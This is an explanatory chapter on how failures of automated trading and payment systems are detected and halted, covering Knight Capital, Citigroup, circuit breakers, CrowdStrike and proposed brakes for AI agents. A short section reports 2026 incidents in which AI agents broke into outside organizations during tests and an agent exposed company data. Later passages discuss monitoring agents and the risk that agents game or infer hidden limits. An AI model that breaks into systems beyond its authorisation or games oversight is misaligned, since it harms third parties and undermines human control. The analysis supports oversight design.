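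On 27 July Knight began to install new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but Knight didn't test it again after the change.

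At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August an internal system began to email staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Then 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Over 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened. If the emails count as alarms, the detection delay D was negative and R accounts for the whole failure. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC doesn't say how many other automatic messages the same people received that morning, which would help show how easy these emails were to overlook.

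Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up when the market opened, in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display limits or sound alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

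The technicians then tried to find the cause while the router went on trading. They reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers now had the old function too and began to fail in the same way.

Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Suppose that disconnecting the router because of a false alarm would have cost it $1 million in business. Ten more minutes of a real fault would cost about $100 million, so Knight should disconnect first and investigate afterwards even if the chance of a real fault were only 2%. Few technicians would make that decision on their own authority. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they had no procedure for such an incident.

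Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, when the SEC's rule on market access took effect. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

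### Citigroup: 711 warnings, 18 of them in view

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the trade in a field that multiplied the number of units by their price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

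| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors such orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings and shows the first 18; the trader overrides all those that permit it |
| 08:56 | A second pop-up gives the remaining total, about $196 billion; the trader clicks "OK" |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | 284 alerts about unusually large orders reach the covering desk |
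| Within five minutes | An index of European shares falls to just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong figure in a separate risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order, after sales of $1.4 billion |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | The second team has had no reply and follows up |

The alerts appeared within six seconds, but the reaction took almost 14 minutes. Meanwhile, the covering desk phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. It normally looked after orders from outside clients and didn't usually watch for suspended orders from Citigroup's own desks. The second team saw very little of the problem because its system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filters are commonly used to reduce alert fatigue, but this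 one hid the size of the order.

Citigroup's software spread the sales over the day, selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average. At that pace, cancelling the order two minutes after the alerts would have limited the sales to roughly $200 million.

The pop-up was a poor safeguard. According to the PRA, only 65 of its 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader could dismiss all the rest at once without scrolling down. One of those was about the value of the whole basket, but it gave no amount because market data was missing.

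Automatic limits stopped much more of the basket than people did. They removed $255 billion before trading began and suspended a further $163 billion during it. A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the rest. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it for two years.

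Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

### AI agents in 2026: who knew, and when

The person who made the mistake at Citigroup was the first to find it. In the largest AI-agent incident of 2026, the victim announced the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible.

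| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | An agent inside Meta exposes user and company data for two hours before anyone catches it |
| April | Date of the earliest tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
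| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organizations |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its account of the Hugging Face attack |

The July dates for OpenAI come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack with its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic's public disclosure may have come more than three months after the first breach, although a company can tell a victim privately before it tells the public.

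The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent or a credit model would break into a system. To find out what a model can do, developers may give it tools and freedom that no shop would. The Meta case is closer to ordinary use because the agent was working inside the company.

The delays are more relevant to commerce than the attacks. OpenAI had built the test, ran the agents and could read their records, but it still needed a week. A café that rents an agent has far fewer records and nobody whose job is to read them. But the café's agent has a known owner and a short list of suppliers, so a wholesaler that received a strange order would know whom to phone.

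### Duties to report, and what the public lists miss

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

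The duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should begin to matter for credit and benefits when the postponed rules take effect in December 2027. Under this article, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the error. The benefits agency in the earlier example learned of its error from an audit in month 14, so reporting on the last permitted day would have added two weeks to a 14-month delay. Article 73 requires the provider to report to an authority, but not to tell the people whose benefits were wrong.

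Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news reports, so they miss failures that journalists don't hear about, including most near-misses. They also can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the systems that worked. Both trading firms had earlier accidents that would have made useful entries. In October 2011 Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. The SEC published its account two years after the loss, and the PRA published details of Citigroup's 2018 mismatched orders six years after they occurred.

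The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes secure channels through which financial firms share incidents, near-misses and unusual performance. Firms may tell one another more through these channels than they would tell the public, but the channels leave out people such as the café's owner and the benefits claimant.

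### Human approval above a set amount

The same report, published on 10 June 2026, offers 12 non-binding practices for financial firms that use AI, which the FSB calls a menu. The tenth is to match human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the draft included limits on what agents may do, and human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds.

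Approval in advance has an advantage over an alarm. No payment goes through until a reviewer approves it, so a long queue delays honest customers but doesn't let the harm continue.

Reviewers still have to be able to finish each day's requests. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 payments a day, and 3% of them are above $1,000. If every payment above $1,000 needs approval, the bank gets 3,000 requests a day, and at ten minutes each it will again need 63 reviewers. If only 0.2% of payments are above $10,000, raising the threshold to that level cuts the requests to 200, which is about 33 hours of work and manageable for five people. If the bank instead kept the $1,000 threshold and used one reviewer, its records would still show that a human had approved every payment above that amount, but the reviewer would have had only about ten seconds for each.

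A bank will be tempted to set the threshold so that its existing staff can handle the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly complain that monitoring is based on engineering budgets when it should be based on risk.

Thresholds on single transactions also miss damage that builds up from many small ones. Knight's four million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so hardly any would have looked large enough to need approval. A running total would have revealed the problem almost at once. An approval rule should therefore count what the agent has spent in the past hour or day as well as the size of the next payment.

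The Citigroup trader's error shows another weakness of human approval. The second pop-up was a request for approval that correctly gave the total as $196 billion, but it went to the person who had just made the mistake. It would be harder to mislead an approver who hasn't seen the original instruction and has to type in the expected amount before seeing the agent's figure.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents the FSB's June draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. AI reviewers would shorten the review queue, but they may share the blind spots of the agents they check.

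The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says more intensive human oversight will be critical for higher-risk uses, and firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. These triggers could include a new payee, an unusual hour or a fast-growing total, which suits agents better than a limit on the amount alone. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like people.

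PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank would need to reconsider its triggers each time that happens. Otherwise an outdated trigger could stay in place, as at Citigroup, where a limit that made sense in one month of 2020 was still in force two years later.

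Human approval works best for payments that are few, large and able to wait. A supplier's invoice for $50,000 can sit in a queue until the afternoon. A trading program that places thousands of orders a second can't wait for a person to approve each one, so people have to set its limits beforehand and leave software to enforce them.

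## Halting automated systems, and what a halt cannot undo

A trading firm can stop a single order or program, and exchanges can stop trading for everyone. A wider halt can end more harm, but it interrupts more harmless trading.

### From order limits to market-wide halts

| Tool | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | One order that is too large or badly priced | Many small orders |
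| Kill switch | All waiting orders from one program, trader or firm | Trades already made |
| Price band | Trades in one share outside a set range | Trading in related shares and funds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All share trading for a time | Debts that fall due meanwhile, and markets elsewhere |

Since January 2018, EU rules known as RTS 6 have required trading firms that use algorithms to check the price, value and size of each order before sending it. Firms must also count how often a strategy repeats and disable it after a set number of repeats until a designated employee switches it back on. That limit would probably have stopped Knight Capital's router, which kept trading because its old code no longer registered when an order was complete.

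The kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it trades on. The firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

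A kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders, so if Knight had used one at the end of its 45 minutes of erroneous trading, it would still have had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Having the required controls isn't enough either. Citigroup's London firm was subject to the UK version of these rules in 2022, when one of its traders dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

### How a price band works

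US exchanges introduced price bands for individual stocks after the 2010 flash crash. For most of the trading day, the band for a large company's shares is 5% either side of their average price over the previous five minutes. For smaller companies, it is usually 10%.

Suppose the reference price of a large company's share is $40.

1. The band runs from $38 to $42, and nobody may trade outside it.
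2. At 11:00:00, heavy selling brings the lowest price at which anyone offers the share down to $38.
3. Buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at $38. If they do, trading continues.
4. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading at 11:00:15, and the other exchanges must stop too.
5. The pause lasts at least five minutes. The listing exchange then collects buy and sell orders and restarts trading at a single price.

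The 15-second wait prevents one careless order from causing a pause. But the band moves with the price, so a slow fall doesn't trigger one. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would fall about 11% in an hour without touching its band.

The market-wide limits would catch a slow fall in the whole market, because they compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, today's limits are as follows.

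| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day |

The first two limits don't apply after 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day.

### More than a thousand pauses in one day

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

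Many of the pauses made prices less reliable. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of those shares have stopped trading, the firms can't be sure what the fund is worth and can't hedge, so many of them withdraw. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, roughly five times as much as the index.

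One pause could also lead to another if a fund reopened far too low, because its new price band formed around that price and the recovery then hit the top of the band. Exchanges later agreed on common reopening procedures, which allow a longer pause when buyers and sellers are still far apart on price.

The market-wide breaker did better in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it four times.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500's fall by the close |
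|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't mean the halts failed, since the news was bad and a halt can't make companies worth more. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended, but its members were partly judging their own system, and no one can know how those days would have gone without halts.

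### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker, saying that it had drawn prices towards the limits.

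The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today and the market is down 4%. If a 5% fall might close the market, the fund has a reason to sell now instead of waiting for a better price. Other funds reason the same way, and their selling helps cause the halt.

Another weakness of China's breaker was that its limits were only two percentage points apart. If an index moves at random and typically varies by 2% over the rest of the day, it has about a 32% chance of falling another two points before the close, but only about a 0.3% chance of falling another six, the distance between the first two US limits. So China would have had many early closures even if nobody had rushed to sell.

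But chance doesn't easily explain the speed of the fall. On 4 January the index fell from the first limit to the second about six minutes after trading resumed, with roughly an hour and a half of the session left. On the same assumptions, the odds of a fall that fast are about one in 12,000. If the index was twice as volatile as assumed, which is plausible on such a day, the odds rise to about one in 20. The episode suggests a rush but doesn't prove one, because frightened investors might have sold just as quickly without a breaker.

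Studies of other markets have had mixed results on whether prices speed up as they near a limit. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan did so near their upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of the same near the lower one. Abad and Pascual's *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that hit its limit went into a short auction. The working group on March 2020 found no significant rush towards the 7% limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a breaker can raise volatility and make prices more likely to reach the limit.

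These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what traders stand to lose. Traders have more reason to hurry before a halt that stops them selling until the next day than before a five-minute auction. The safest design probably has short first halts and widely spaced limits.

### Crypto markets without a common halt

On 10 October 2025, after US stock markets had closed for the weekend, Donald Trump announced a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency markets never close, and their exchanges have no common circuit breaker. Over about a day, exchanges forcibly closed positions worth more than $19 billion, held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. The traders' losses were smaller than that total.

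The forced sales were automatic. Suppose a trader puts down $10,000 to buy $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position a little before that. The sale lowers the price, which can push another trader's deposit below the minimum and force another sale. The branching ratio of this cascade, meaning the average number of further sales that each forced sale directly triggers, rises when traders borrow more or when fewer buyers are waiting.

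Some exchanges ran out of buyers for the positions they had to close, so they closed the positions of traders who had been making money. A trader who owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall as insurance could lose that insurance while the price was still falling.

Exchanges also relied on different prices. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had used USDe as collateral on Binance lost positions because of the lower price there. Binance later paid about $283 million to compensate users for this and similar problems with two other tokens. A rule that compared prices across exchanges before closing anyone's position might have prevented much of this, and Binance could have adopted it alone.

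It is less clear that a halt across all exchanges would have helped. Traders would have had time to add to their deposits, and buyers could have returned. But an exchange that halted alone would have trapped its customers while prices moved elsewhere. Some crypto exchanges also run on code that no single company can pause.

### Seventy-eight minutes and millions of repairs

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which is fast for a software company, but Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million machines.

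Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, so they couldn't download a correction. Staff had to start those machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often in person. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next several days.

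Each computer crashed almost as soon as the update arrived, so no monitor could have satisfied D + R < T for that machine. CrowdStrike could still have protected most machines by sending the update to a few first. If it had started with 1% of the 8.5 million and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. After the incident, it adopted staged releases for such updates.

But staging slows down urgent repairs. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) warns that attackers can study a security patch and exploit the flaw it fixes on systems that don't yet have it. She wants firms to install patches quickly, but cites CrowdStrike as an example of how software updates can cause disruption. An hour's wait after the first 1% seems a reasonable compromise for most patches, but a company under attack might sensibly skip it.

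### Graduated brakes for AI agents

An AI agent can have an order limit and a kill switch, like any trading program. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes circuit breakers for an enclosed market in which agents trade with one another. Monitors would look for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

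The market would start with a small response, such as charging certain fast-moving agents more per transaction or limiting how many requests they can make. If that failed, it could pause everything except essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full trading would resume once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

A false alarm does little harm if the first step only slows one agent for ten minutes, so the market can use a sensitive trigger for that step and a much stricter one for a full pause. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't test the breakers.

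Agents can also delegate tasks, a problem that stock exchanges seldom face. Suppose the café's purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare wholesalers, and the second asks a third to place the order. Switching off the first agent would not stop the third from buying. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to keep track of every task an agent has started or passed on, so that a stop can reach all of them. They also want procedures for safely restarting work after an unnecessary stop. Without them, the café's agent might place the same order again when it restarts.

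One proposal would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to make it harder to game, whereas stock exchanges publish the limits that trigger a halt. Hidden limits could also weaken the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a limit is reached, because agents wouldn't know where the limit was. But honest firms would find it harder to plan for a halt, and agents might infer the limits from earlier halts.

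Two other tools would suit agents that buy goods. One is a trigger based on the combined activity of a whole population of agents. Suppose 1,000 cafés each have an agent that normally places one $70 order a day, with a limit of $80 per order. A bad update makes each agent order five times. Every order is within its limit, but the total rises from $70,000 to $350,000. A trigger set at twice the usual total would fire during the second round of orders, if someone can see all the orders and knows which agents to count together.

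The other is a mandatory delay. In the earlier example of a café whose agent kept repeating an order, the alarm and the manager's response took 25 minutes, but the wholesaler loaded its vans after 20. If the wholesaler had to hold every automated order for ten minutes before loading it, loading would start after 30 minutes and the manager could cancel in time. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for milk, but it could ruin a firm trying to sell shares in a falling market.

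Reid and colleagues describe three settings in which agents operate, and who could impose a delay or a trigger depends on the setting. A company that governs every agent involved can do it alone. On a shared platform, the operator could write either one into the rules. On the open internet, the task would fall to payment networks, model providers or governments, each with only part of the necessary power.

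### A market-wide stop for AI trading

In the same speech, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Breeden also raised, as a question for research, whether markets need new guardrails to slow or halt everyone's trading if faulty AI models set off a crash. These would be modelled on circuit breakers and kill switches. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets that show which features of AI agents make them act alike.

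Journalists saw a change of policy in the speech. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* notes that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, was more cautious in September. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he said regulation was not the right place to start and wanted rigorous testing first, followed by "credible points of intervention".

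The need for ways to halt AI agents may not be urgent. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 46% of those that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

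Breeden didn't say who would trigger a stop or which systems it would cover. An exchange could trigger one quickly, and with a rule based on prices, nobody would have to judge whether AI is to blame. But such a rule already exists for shares, so a new one would matter mainly for markets that lack one. The economist Tobias Adrian warned at the same forum, in a text published by the ECB (2026), that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Buyers and sellers there often deal directly, and there may be no central place to halt trading.

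A central bank or market regulator could order a halt across several markets, but only within its own country, and the crash might be over before officials agreed to act. The provider of a faulty model could cut it off within minutes. That would stop the automated traders that relied on it in every country, but it would also cut off every hospital and café that used the model and leave banks holding positions that their software could no longer manage.

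Stopping only AI agents, rather than all trading, could make a crash worse if the agents are buying more than they sell. Suppose that each second, traders want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 900. Agents account for 600 of the shares for sale and 700 of those wanted. Without the agents, other traders want to sell 400 shares but buy only 200, so the excess of shares for sale doubles from 100 to 200. Before stopping the agents, an authority would need to know whether they were buying or selling more. It would also need each order to identify the model behind it, which the algorithm codes on EU orders don't necessarily do.

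Halting a system can also cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among members from banks, technology companies and universities. Some worried that a kill switch used to shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. Members also said that agents may act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. The minutes give the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

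A broad halt should probably exempt payments, because blocking them could make false halts cost more than the trigger saves. Suppose a real meltdown happens once in 20 years and a halt prevents $2 billion of damage, but the trigger also fires by mistake once a year. If each false halt costs $50 million, 20 years of them cost $1 billion, and the trigger is worth having. If the halt also blocks payments and each false halt costs $500 million, the total is $10 billion, five times what the trigger saves. All these figures are assumed, and nobody yet has the evidence to replace them.

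### Can monitoring reduce irreversible harm?

Some economists doubt that any runtime control, however fast, can reduce the most serious risks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

One model treats reversible and irreversible harm differently. Detection can work against a reversible drift, such as an agent gradually starting to overpay suppliers who will refund the money, as long as the monitor notices and corrects the drift before it goes too far. The model represents an irreversible event as a sudden jump. The chance that it ever happens depends only on its underlying rate, so that chance is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening at runtime.

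A simplified version shows why. If irreversible events happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

With λ at 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. The formula contains neither the detection delay D nor the reaction time R, so the chance is the same whether the alarm comes one second or one month after the event. Removing half of the agents' dangerous permissions might halve λ, which would cut the chance to about 9.5%.

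The conclusion depends on Nagaraj and Lee's explicit premise that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Given that premise, the result is almost unavoidable, because a check that can't stop an action can't make it less likely. The important question is how many real actions fit the premise.

Prior approval lowers λ directly. If a reviewer sees every dangerous action before it happens and stops 80% of the harmful ones, λ falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the ten-year chance falls to about 4%. Nagaraj and Lee might call such a check prevention, which would make the disagreement partly about words. But the reviewer still has to detect that something is wrong, so detection can reduce irreversible harm if it comes early enough.

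Settlement delays keep an action reversible for longer. US share trades settle on the next business day, which leaves some time to cancel obvious mistakes. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. They cancelled Knight's trades in only six of 154 stocks, because prices in the others had not moved far enough. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

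In February 2016 hackers sent 35 false instructions to move nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank blocked 30, but the other five went through and moved $101 million. Bangladesh recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, after a bank queried a misspelt name. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. Review before payment stopped most of the theft and a delay along the way saved some of the rest, but an alarm could do little once the money had reached the casinos.

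The premise does hold in some cases. Nobody can recall data that an attacker has already copied, and the CrowdStrike update crashed each machine before anyone could review what it was doing there. Nagaraj and Lee's result also concerns the chance that an irreversible event ever happens, which is only part of what people care about. If a faulty agent would make 100 equal, irrecoverable payments, stopping it after the first leaves that chance unchanged but saves 99% of the money.

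They mainly recommend limiting how far financial firms depend on any one AI model. They argue that a shared model creates a risk that doesn't shrink as more firms join, and that it attracts attackers. Suppose finding a flaw in a model costs an attacker $1 million, and exploiting it brings in $50,000 from each firm that uses the model. Attacking ten firms brings in only $500,000, but attacking 100 brings in $5 million. Each firm also has too little reason to protect itself, because part of the benefit goes to other firms.

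Nagaraj and Lee describe their numerical parameters as illustrative and say that matching them to real data is the central open problem. A regulator therefore can't yet use their work to estimate how much risk a second or third model would remove, or to judge whether that reduction would justify the cost.
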